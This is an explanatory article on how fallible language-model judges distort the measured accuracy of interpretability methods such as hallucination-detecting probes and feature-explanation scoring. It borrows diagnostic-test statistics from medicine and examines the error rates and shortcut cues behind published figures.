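# Judging interpretability methods when the reference labels come from a fallible model

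## What is being tested, and against what

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a language model is doing from the numbers inside it. Its methods produce verdicts, for instance that a date in an answer is made up, or that an internal unit responds to legal citations. These verdicts need to be checked, but human checking is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a second language model, which also makes mistakes.

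*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tests a small classifier meant to catch invented facts while a model is still writing them. The researchers prompted Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, for long answers full of names, dates and citations. They attached the classifier to this model. It takes the model's internal numbers at each token (a word or piece of a word) and outputs a probability that the token belongs to an invented entity. The reference labels came from Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, which was given access to web search. Claude picked out the entities, searched for evidence on each, and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if it received either of the last two labels. Against these labels the classifier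 reached an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose one of the answers names a real county surveyor who appears in a paper archive and nowhere on the web. Claude finds nothing and labels a true statement in the test set as an invention. The classifier's score then falls if it correctly leaves the name unflagged and rises if it wrongly flags it, which it might do if the name was as rare in Llama's training text as it is on the web. Obeso and colleagues call Claude's labels "ground-truth", although they audited a sample and found a fair number of errors.

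### Truth, label and verdict

Three things go into that 0.87. D is the truth, which is 1 if the entity is invented and 0 if it is not (the letter comes from medicine, where it stands for disease). R is the reference label, here the one from Claude, and the model that supplies it is the judge. T is the verdict of the method under test, here the classifier. A reader of the paper would like to know P(T=1 | D=1), the probability that the classifier flags an entity that is in fact invented. The experiment instead measures P(T=1 | R=1), the probability that the classifier flags an entity that Claude has labelled invented. The two are guaranteed to be equal only if R matches D on every item.

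The same substitution occurs in dentistry. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that detect inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the "correct" answers came from experts reading the same images that the system had processed. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% when researchers compared it with people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% when a different group compared it with three-dimensional scans that specialists read blind. The two evaluations also differed in size and in patients, so the choice of reference may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reader who took 92.3% as the rate at which the product finds disease could be badly misled.

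### The methods under test

The methods being tested start from a language model's activations. The model turns words into long lists of numbers, transforms the lists layer by layer, and turns the result back into words. The lists in the middle are its activations.

Obeso and colleagues' detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input and predicts one property. In its simplest form, it computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The detector learned from labelled examples, which also came from Claude.

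Probes can only test for properties that somebody has thought of in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders don't need a predefined list. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call the units that carry the weights features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) applied the technique to the model Claude 3 Sonnet, using a training penalty that keeps nearly all features at zero on any given stretch of text.

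Features have no names at first, so a person or a language model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes down what they have in common. This description is called a feature explanation. Researchers first automated the process for single neurons of the early model GPT-2, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). Each explanation must then be scored. The pipeline in *DECODE* (2026) uses twenty activating passages per feature and scores each explanation by how well it separates passages that activate the feature from random passages that do not.

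Activation readers describe an activation directly in words, without a catalogue of features. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to accept another model's activations in the middle of a prompt and answer questions about them. In one test, the reader had to name a secret word that the target model had been trained to hint at but never state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of models in which one describes an activation in English and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

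D stands for something different in each method, and it is easier to learn for some methods than for others. Someone could check in a library whether the county surveyor existed. It is harder to check whether an explanation fits a feature, because the explanation also covers text that nobody has sampled. Readings from activation readers can be harder still to check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a reading that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it, an error that is easy to catch by looking at the text. But a reading may also be that a model privately suspects it is being tested, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that they cannot check such readings against ground truth, since the model's beliefs are unobservable. They instead tested whether the readings were more frequent on transcripts that look like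 tests than on ordinary use, and found that they were. This is evidence that the readings track something relevant, but it does not give an error rate.

### Measures of accuracy

The usual measures are easiest to define on a hypothetical set of 1,000 entities, 200 of which are invented. The table groups the entities by their true status, the judge's label and the probe's prediction, with 1 for "invented" and 0 for "real". Its two columns give counts for two hypothetical judges. Only the first column matters until the discussion of conditional independence.

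| Truth (D) | Judge's label (R) | Probe's verdict (T) | Items, independent errors | Items, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 144 | 158 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 36 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 72 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 72 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 648 | 700 |

Prevalence is the share of items that truly have the property, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of items with the property that a labeller calls positive. The probe flags 144 + 16 = 160 of the 200 invented entities, so its sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of items without the property that a labeller calls negative. The probe calls 72 + 648 = 720 of the other 800 items negative, so its specificity is 90%. The judge is also a labeller, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

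Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive values measure how often a given verdict is correct. The probe flags 240 entities, of which 160 are invented, so its positive predictive value is 67%. It passes 760, of which 720 are real, so its negative predictive value is 95%. People often mistake sensitivity for positive predictive value. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, compares this to reasoning that because dogs tend to have four legs, an animal with four legs is probably a dog. The difference matters most when the property is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 entities were invented, the same probe would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag 98 real ones. Its positive predictive value would fall to 14%, while its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same.

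Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. For the probe that is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A perfect test has a J of one. A test that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but no specificity, so its J is zero. A test that flags items at random also has a J of zero. Because J is a single number, it doesn't show which kind of error a test makes. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* points out that a sensitivity of 0.9 with a specificity of 0.7 gives the same J as the reverse.

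Most probes output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more invented entities but also wrongly flags more real ones. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of invented entities caught against the share of real ones wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The AUC is the area under that curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half. J is highest at the threshold where the curve is furthest above the diagonal line of pure guessing, as Weisstein notes in *Youden's J Statistic*. A probe with a high AUC can still have a fairly modest result at any one threshold. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, Obeso and colleagues' probe caught about 65% of those labelled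 hallucinated, which is a J of about 0.55. All of these figures use R in place of the D in the definitions.

### Independent and shared errors

Two labellers are conditionally independent when, among items with the same true status, one is equally likely to err whether or not the other does. The first column of counts satisfies this. The judge wrongly flags 80 of the 800 real entities, and the probe also flags 8 of those 80, or 10%, which is the rate at which it flags real entities overall. The judge misses 20 invented entities, and the probe also misses 4 of those, or 20%, which is its miss rate for invented entities overall.

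Two conditionally independent labellers still agree on most items, because both are usually right, and they sometimes make the same mistake by chance. Conditional independence only rules out agreement beyond what accuracy and chance would produce.

In the second column it fails. Judge and probe have the same sensitivity and specificity as before, but now the probe flags 60 of the 80 real entities that the judge wrongly flags, and misses 18 of the 20 invented ones that the judge misses. The overlap is deliberately large to make the effect easy to see. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, which deals with diagnostic tests on animals, gives a simple measure of this overlap. For true negatives, it is the share of items that both labellers correctly call negative, minus the product of their specificities. This is 648/800 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 in the first column and 700/800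 − 0.81 = 0.065 in the second. A positive result means that the two labellers agree more than their separate accuracies can explain.

A researcher who has R and T but no D would measure the probe against the judge's labels and report a sensitivity of 58% in the first column and 84% in the second. The probe's true sensitivity is 80% in both.

There are ordinary reasons to expect the second kind of table. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) calls independence a convenient assumption that may be dubious in practice. Some patients are borderline cases whom anyone might misjudge, and clinicians with similar training tend to misclassify the same patients in similar ways. In the dental studies, the expert and the AI system will also both miss any lesion that does not show up on the X-ray, however different they are otherwise.

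### Why medicine met the problem first

Epidemiologists faced the problem of fallible reference labels decades before interpretability researchers began training probes. New diagnostic tests are developed because they are cheaper, faster or easier on the patient, and the natural way to evaluate one is to compare it with the test already in use. That older test is seldom perfect. A definitive check may exist, but it can cost too much or put the patient at risk. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

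Much of the vocabulary comes from medical diagnostic testing. The terms sensitivity and specificity go back to Yerushalmy's *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947) and his studies of how much radiologists differ when they read X-rays. Youden proposed the index J in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950), remarking that the search for an unerring test produces a series of partly successful ones. Epidemiologists call the new test the index test and the benchmark the reference standard. They reserve "gold standard" for a benchmark with no errors, and call the distortion from using anything less reference standard bias. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on what to do when the gold standard is missing or the reference is imperfect.

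Scoring a probe against a language model's labels is much like scoring a new blood test against an older one. In both cases, the new method is faster and less expensive than its benchmark, and the benchmark is sometimes wrong. The methods medicine uses to deal with this problem may not carry over, because they rest on assumptions about how tests go wrong, and a language model may go wrong differently. A high score could come from a good probe and a nearly flawless judge, or from a weaker probe that fails on the same items as its judge. The question is therefore when agreement with a fallible judge shows how accurate a method is, and what else a researcher needs to know to draw that conclusion.

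## Model-made labels for probes, and how accurate they are

Researchers can use a judge's labels to train a probe, to test its predictions, or both. Errors in the training labels may make the probe worse. If the test labels are wrong, the probe's measured accuracy is less reliable, and researchers can't tell this from the score alone.

Obeso and colleagues used labels from Claude for both training and testing. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for both in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probe is trained to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations and rated how much was at stake in each. It rated the test conversations in the same way, and the researchers dropped those it labelled ambiguous.

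In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) reused four of those test sets with GPT-4o's labels unchanged, so any mistakes in those labels now affect a second set of results. To make training data, Checkervarty asked four language models to write conversations of a given type, such as ones where the assistant ignores an instruction, and used the requested type as the label.

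A probe trained on a judge model's labels may learn the judge's quirks along with the property it is meant to detect. Fujikawa and Sato (2026) warn in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* that such a probe could learn "the judge's idiosyncrasies rather than factual error". How much this matters depends on how often the judge is wrong and which cases it gets wrong.

### How Claude labels an entity

Obeso and colleagues wanted answers with many invented facts. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 fact-seeking prompts, and added a set ten times as large, with questions on narrow technical topics, biographies, research citations and court cases.

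Claude received each answer in full. Besides searching and labelling, it had to copy every entity word for word and add a short note on the evidence. An entity had to be both real and correct in context, so a real journal would count as an error if the answer credited it with the wrong article. Claude was told to overlook small technicalities and to answer "Insufficient Information" rather than guess when it could not confirm an obscure claim.

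That last instruction is sensible for a fact-checker, but here it adds false positives to the test set. That label counts as hallucinated, and Claude cautiously gives it to some true but obscure statements, like the one about the county surveyor.

Claude also sometimes annotated text that was not in the answer. In one example, it corrected the size of an investment by Accel Partners in Facebook, although the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. The pipeline therefore discards any entity it cannot match exactly to the answer. This removes invented entities but does not correct wrong labels on real ones.

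The probe reads activations from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. An entity's score is the highest probability the probe assigns to any of its tokens, since a phrase like "born in 2002" may be wrong only in its final digits. The simplest version, a linear probe, leaves the model unchanged. Another version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inserted into the earlier layers, so training also changes the activations the probe reads.

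The probe with adapters reached an AUC of 0.90 on Llama-3.3-70B's answers to the LongFact prompts, compared with 0.87 for the linear probe. The best other method, semantic entropy, reached 0.71. It samples several continuations and measures how much they differ in meaning.

All of these methods are scored against the same test labels, but only the probes were trained on labels from the same source, so some of their lead could come from learning how Claude tends to label. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the linear probe also led on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions with known answers, where the judge only has to compare two answers. The probe scored 0.95 there, against 0.84 for the best method that was not a probe.

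### Checking labels against a person

Obeso and colleagues recruited one person to check a random sample of 50 entities by searching the web, without seeing Claude's labels. The person and Claude agreed on 42 of the 50 (84%).

Fifty is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, has its ends at

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of items, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.84 and n = 50 the interval runs from 71% to 92%. In other words, the rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. Narrowing this to about three points either way would take roughly 570 items.

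A larger sample wouldn't solve two other problems. The researchers don't break down the eight disagreements by type, so a reader can't tell whether Claude tends to miss inventions or to flag true statements. The agreement rate also depends on how common inventions are. If 80% of the sampled entities were real, a judge that called everything real would agree with a perfect annotator 80% of the time.

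The person may be wrong too, and we can't estimate how often from only one annotator. This one relied on web search, as Claude did, so neither would have found the surveyor. The sample also came from entities that Claude had already picked out, so it contains no information about inventions that Claude missed. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this last point, which is why they also ran a test with planted errors.

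### Planting errors

For this test, they had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages as conversational answers. They then had a model insert specific mistakes, such as a wrong date or a misattributed quotation, and recorded where each one was. The 100 resulting texts contained 904 planted errors. Claude, using its usual procedure, found 729 of them (80.6%). It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities it picked out from unchanged text.

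Claude correctly labelled all 729 planted errors that it picked out, but it missed another 175. The researchers score the probe only on entities Claude has picked out, so the missed errors never enter the test set, and flagging them doesn't affect the probe's score. The figures of 80.6% and 84.2% therefore shouldn't be read as the sensitivity and specificity of the test labels. The missed errors do affect training, where tokens outside any entity count as correct, though with a tenth of the weight.

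On this evidence, the main fault in the test labels is false alarms. Suppose Claude picks out 1,000 entities, of which 200 are invented, and its error rates match those in the planted test. It would correctly label all 200 invented entities and 674 of the 800 real ones. But it would label the other 126 real entities as hallucinated, so almost four in ten of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. Overall, it would be right 87% of the time, which is consistent with the 84% from the human check.

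Obeso and colleagues note that labelling errors limit how well any probe can appear to do. They also think the planted test may overstate Claude's accuracy, since Wikipedia's facts are easier to verify than the claims in a typical Llama answer. On obscure material, the false-alarm rate could well be higher than 15.8%. A smaller concern is that the test could understate Claude's accuracy. If the rewriting introduced other mistakes, some apparent false alarms were correct, although the researchers say they saw no sign of this. Each text also contains about nine planted errors, so the 904 errors provide less information than 904 independent cases would.

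Planting errors still has an advantage over the human check, because the researchers know where they put the errors and don't need to rely on anyone to spot them. But they can't know whether the errors a model makes up on its own resemble the planted ones. A wrong date in an otherwise accurate paragraph about a famous battle, for example, is probably easier to catch than a plausible scholar who never existed.

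### Relabelling with a second model

Obeso and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4, a stronger model from the same company, relabel 224 answers written by Llama-3.1-8B. With the new labels, the AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 for the probe built on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the probe built on Llama-3.3-70B. They conclude that the labels don't depend much on the choice of annotator.

The result shows that the probe's score is not specific to one model's labels. If Claude Sonnet 4 had labelled almost at random, a better annotator should have changed the score by far more than 0.01. We would also expect a small rise if Opus 4 made somewhat fewer mistakes.

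But the agreement between the two annotators is weak evidence that either set of labels is accurate. They are related models with access to web search, and they could easily share a tendency to treat a lack of online evidence as a sign of invention. Both would then wrongly label the surveyor as invented. The AUC could have risen because Opus 4's labels are closer to the truth, or because its mistakes are more like the probe's. To find out which, someone would have to check the entities that the two annotators label differently.

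### A full error table

Fujikawa and Sato train a hallucination detector on labels from GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, which classifies each answer as hallucinated or factual. For each learned feature, the detector uses the strongest value across all tokens in the answer. They test the detector against labels from the same model.

To check the judge, they used TruthfulQA, a benchmark with human labels for correct and incorrect answers. They drew 2,000 answers and discarded those that the judge judged differently when queried again, which left 1,853.

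| | People: incorrect | People: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: incorrect | 869 | 83 |
| Judge: correct | 4 | 897 |

The judge agrees with the human labels on 1,766 of 1,853 answers (95.3%). Most of its mistakes are false alarms. It flags 83 of 980 correct answers as incorrect (8.5%) and misses 4 of 873 incorrect ones (0.5%). Fujikawa and Sato say the false alarms are typically correct answers that are hedged or incompletely phrased.

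A judge with these rates swapped would miss 8.5% of incorrect answers and wrongly flag 0.5% of correct ones. It would score about 96% on the same benchmark, so the two judges would look nearly equal on accuracy alone. But on a set of 1,000 answers of which 50 are incorrect, GPT-5 mini, at its TruthfulQA rates, would catch practically all 50 and wrongly flag about 80 correct answers, so most of its "hallucinated" labels would be wrong. The other judge would catch 46 and wrongly flag 4 or 5.

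TruthfulQA dates from 2022, so GPT-5 mini's training data may include the benchmark's questions and answers, which could make the model look like a better judge than it is.

A bigger problem with applying these rates elsewhere is that they come from short questions, where GPT-5 mini has a reference answer to compare with. Fujikawa and Sato also use it to label long answers to LongFact prompts, where it has no reference answer or web search and relies only on what it learned in training. They state that the TruthfulQA check does not establish the accuracy of those labels, and they report no human check of them.

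Their own counts suggest that the error rates are different on long answers. In one LongFact test set, GPT-5 mini labelled 75 of 1,471 answers from Llama-3.3-70B as hallucinated. With a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, it would have flagged about 125 even if every answer had been factual, so its false-alarm rate on these answers must be lower. But a judge with nothing to compare an answer against may label more answers as factual whether or not they are. It would then also miss more real errors, and the 0.5% miss rate would not carry over either.

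### Error rates that change with the prompt

The wording of the judge's instructions can also matter. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, study a detector that uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, to measure how closely an answer is tied to the passage it should be based on. GPT-4o supplied the hallucination labels. To validate them, three team members each labelled about 100 answers per dataset, and the researchers kept the answers on which all three agreed. They then compared GPT-4o's labels with the human ones under five prompts.

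They report accuracy (a), precision (q, another name for positive predictive value) and recall (r, another name for sensitivity). Together these determine the false-alarm rate, which they do not report. The prevalence is

π = (1 − a) / ((1 − r) + r(1 − q)/q)

and the false-alarm rate is π·r(1 − q) / (q(1 − π)). On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, all five prompts give a prevalence of about 67%. They should match, since the human labels are the same each time. The error rates come out as follows.

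| Prompt | Accuracy | Missed hallucinations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 13% | 32% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 17% |
| 3 | 74% | 12% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 83% | 11% | 29% |

GPT-4o's misses hardly change with the prompt, but its false alarms vary threefold, and under the third prompt it flagged more than half of the sound answers. Bazarova and colleagues take their results as evidence that GPT-4o agrees with people regardless of the prompt, which is a fair description of the misses but not of the false alarms.

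These rates are based on few cases. Any two of the three annotators agreed on about 81% of answers, which implies that all three agreed on roughly 70%. If that holds for CoQA, about 70 answers remained, and only about two dozen of those were free of hallucination, so a single answer changes the false-alarm rate by around four points. On SQuAD, another reading-comprehension dataset, the same calculation gives rates that vary much less, from 11% to 14%, so the effect of wording may be peculiar to CoQA.

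The error rates in the table may also differ from those of the finished dataset. Keeping only unanimous answers probably removes the hardest ones, which makes GPT-4o look more accurate. But the final procedure for CoQA and SQuAD first compares each answer with the known one, and GPT-4o checks only those that look wrong, which should prevent many of the false alarms. GPT-4o alone labels the news summaries from a third dataset, XSum, which the published rates don't cover.

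### What studies publish

Other studies give a single figure for agreement, often with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is (p₀ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept its own label proportions but assigned the labels at random. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that people agreed with a Gemini judge on all 200 examples in one setting, and on 83.3% and 85.8% in two others, with kappas of 0.75 and 0.74. Kappa keeps a judge from scoring well by always giving the most common label, but it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

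*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) studies what goes wrong when researchers disable parts of a model, and uses a judge model to sort the failures into loss of coherence, failure to retrieve a fact, and "Other". One of the researchers labelled 50 cases blind and agreed with the judge on 39, or 78%. In 40 of those cases, both chose either incoherence or failed retrieval, the distinction the study relies on, and they agreed on 37. In the other ten, at least one of them chose "Other", and they agreed on only two. The judge therefore seems reliable enough for the study's main comparison but close to useless for the "Other" category, a difference that the overall 78% doesn't show.

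Researchers can also check many labels by hand without reporting an error rate. For two of the three properties in Checkervarty's study, whether a reply is harmful and whether it follows instructions, two judges had to agree on each label, and people verified 30–40% of the samples. McKenzie and colleagues labelled subsets of their test data by hand and describe the consistency with GPT-4o as high, though what counts as "high-stakes" depends partly on how the term is defined, unlike whether a date is wrong.

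A handful of papers is too few to estimate how often probe papers include full error tables. These tables would take little work to provide, since anyone who has computed an agreement rate for a yes-or-no label already has the four counts.

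## Language models as scorers of feature explanations

When a judge labels entities for a probe, nobody knows for certain which of its labels are right. With feature explanations, the reference is exact, because anyone who has the model and its sparse autoencoder can run a passage through both and measure how strongly a feature fires on each token. Researchers don't know how good the explanation is, so they have a judge predict the feature's activity from it.

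*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on words like "circular" and "round". A language model explained it as firing on words that describe round shapes. One passage used to test this explanation mentions the eleventh round of a competition, and the researchers can look up whether the feature fires there. If the judge predicts this wrongly, the explanation may not fit what the feature does with this other sense of "round", or the explanation may be fine and the judge may have applied it badly. The score doesn't distinguish between these two errors. It can also be too high if something other than the explanation reveals the answer.

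### Four ways of scoring

In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the judge predicts the activation of every token in a set of passages, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between prediction and fact:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

Here a is a token's true activation, p is the predicted one, bars mark averages, and the sums run over all tokens in all passages. Suppose the feature fires at 0, 0, 8 and 0 on the four words "the small round table", and the judge predicts 0, 2, 6 and 0. Then r is 32/√(48 × 24), or 0.94. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would leave r unchanged, so the judge's predictions don't need to be in the feature's units.

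Detection takes less computation, because the judge only says whether the feature fires anywhere in a passage. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) scores these answers by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's index, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect answers give 1. Jin and colleagues instead use plain accuracy over 15 passages per feature.

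Fuzzing puts brackets around some tokens in the passage, and the judge says whether those tokens fit the explanation. The feature fires on the bracketed tokens in positive items but not in negative ones. The formula is the same as for detection.

Purity turns the procedure around. The judge rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the explained concept, and the researchers discard the 1s. They then rank the remaining passages by how strongly the feature fires and compute the average precision,

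AP = (1/m) Σ P(k)

where m is the number of passages rated 2, the sum runs over the ranks k at which those passages appear, and P(k) is the share of the top k passages that are rated 2. If the ratings from the top down are 2, 2, 0, 2, 0, the average precision is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. In this score the judge's ratings are the reference and the feature's activations are what the researchers test against them, so purity has the same weakness as the probe evaluations.

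### A rule that ignores the explanation

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, stores fuzzing runs along with the judges' answers. Chen took 500 random features of GPT-2 small and the 1,001 runs stored for them, nearly all judged by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. The judges had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838. Chen then tested a rule that gives "yes" whenever the middle token of the passage is marked, regardless of the explanation or the text, and it scored 0.979.

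The rule works because of how the website's software cuts and marks the passages. Each positive item is a window of 17 tokens centred on the point where the feature fires most strongly, and the software marks the tokens where it fires strongly. In 91.3% of activating examples, the peak falls on the ninth token. In negative items, the software places the marks at random but resets the random seed each time, so they keep landing in the same places and rarely on the ninth token.

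Chen acknowledges that the stored runs don't record which tokens were marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code, but had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong guess would affect only the positions of the marks in the negative items, so Chen also computed what the rule would score if those positions were random. Negative items carry 3.6 marks on average, so about 21% of them would have a mark on the middle token by chance, and the rule would wrongly accept them. The rule's score then falls to 0.880, and it beats the judges on 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is indistinguishable from chance.

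A second rule avoids the problem because it only counts the marks. Positive items have 1.9 marks on average and negative items have 3.6, regardless of the seed. Answering "yes" whenever the count differs from the number used in the negatives scores 0.969. The claim that someone could beat the stored judges without an explanation is therefore reliable, though the figure of 0.979 is less so.

How well can such rules do in general? Suppose a rule looks only at the marks and says "yes" to a share q₊ of positive items and q₋ of negative ones. Its balanced accuracy is ½(1 + q₊ − q₋). The difference q₊ − q₋ can't exceed the total variation distance between the two sets of marks, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that positives and negatives give to any group of mark patterns. This gives

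balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + TV)

or, in terms of Youden's index, J ≤ TV. If positive and negative items drew their marks from the same distribution, TV would be zero and every rule of this kind would score exactly 0.5. A pipeline could achieve this by copying the marks of a random positive item onto each negative one. Chen derives this remedy but did not build it.

Other pipelines have similar flaws. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's open-source scoring tool, no longer centres its windows by default, but it always marks the same slot in its negative items. A rule that rejects any item with a mark in that slot scores 0.978. Delphi also reuses a seed when it picks passages, so 10 of each feature's 50 test passages had already appeared among the examples used to write the explanation. On a small set of newer Neuronpedia runs for a Google model, with longer windows, the middle-token rule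 is almost useless at 0.552, while the counting rule scores 0.981 and the judges score 0.794.

Simulation has a cue of its own. OpenAI's 2023 release lists each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. On 400 of these neurons, predicting constant activity throughout the first five passages and none afterwards gives a correlation of 0.227, whereas GPT-4's published simulations reach 0.160. GPT-4 did not see the passages in this order, so it can't have used the cue. The comparison does show that a correlation pooled over all tokens can reward picking out the right passages as well as the right words. Chen separates the two with the identity

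r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

where r_w is the correlation within passages, r_b is the correlation between passage averages, and η² and η̂² are the shares of variance that lie between passages in the true and the predicted activations. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options, scored 0.197 on the same neurons. Of its lead of 0.037 over GPT-4, 0.027 came from the second term. It was mainly better at telling active passages from inactive ones.

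### Whether the cue changes the results

A cue in the test items is harmless if judges don't notice it, and nearly harmless if it raises every feature's score by the same amount. To see whether the judges used the middle-token cue, Chen searched the first 50 features for items where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, and found only 16 per judge. The judges accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 positive items with an unmarked middle token and rejected all 5 negative items with a marked one, so they don't seem to have followed the cue, though 16 items is a small sample. It is less clear whether they used the counting cue. They were more accurate on features where the counting rule also did well, but this could be because sharply firing features are easier in general.

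A model can learn such cues through training. Chen trained a small network on the stored passages to predict activations, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same network reached 0.438 when trained without any explanations.

To test whether centring harmed the ranking of features, Chen compared Jev's scores for 49 features on the centred windows with its scores on windows cut from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position. The average correlation was 0.478 on the centred windows and 0.331 on the others, though the windows also differed in length and in how many were inactive. The two sets of scores ranked the features fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The centred scores also correlated with the middle-token rule's performance on each feature, but more weakly, at 0.51. Chen concluded, under a criterion fixed in advance, that harm to the ranking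 was "not shown".

This does not show that there was no distortion. When Chen ran the same test on artificial data, it detected a distortion only when the window layout had a weight of at least 60% in the scores, so it would have missed a moderate reshuffling. The result also covers only one judge and one autoencoder.

The best evidence that judges use explanations comes from the web-text windows. When Chen gave Jev an explanation of a different feature, its correlation dropped from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's dropped from 0.194 to 0.019. This shuffled-explanation control is easy to run but isn't enough on its own, because a judge can respond to explanations and still do worse than a rule that ignores them. On the centred windows, Llama's correlation was 0.386, while always predicting a peak on the middle token gave 0.720. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best such rule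 next to the judge's.

The difference between two explanations' scores is easier to trust than either score alone. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) applies this kind of scoring to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. A language model predicted from a written explanation when an expert would be used. On the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, the new explanations scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on token statistics. A cue that helped both equally could inflate both scores, but it would not account for the difference between them.

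### Scores that move with the pipeline

Even without shortcuts, a score is of little use if it changes with each measurement. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by scoring features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They used four text collections, five random draws of example passages, two models to write the explanations, and three paraphrases of each explanation. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

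Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where the first variance is between features and the second is between repeated scores of the same feature. A value of 1 means that repeated scores are identical. By the usual convention, anything below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the same feature's scores vary more than chance differences between features would predict. Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second.

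| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explaining model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Some of the variation in the first row is justified, because a feature for legal language may deserve a different score on computer code than on court reports. That reason doesn't apply to the second row, where the draws come from the same collection. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical explanations, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

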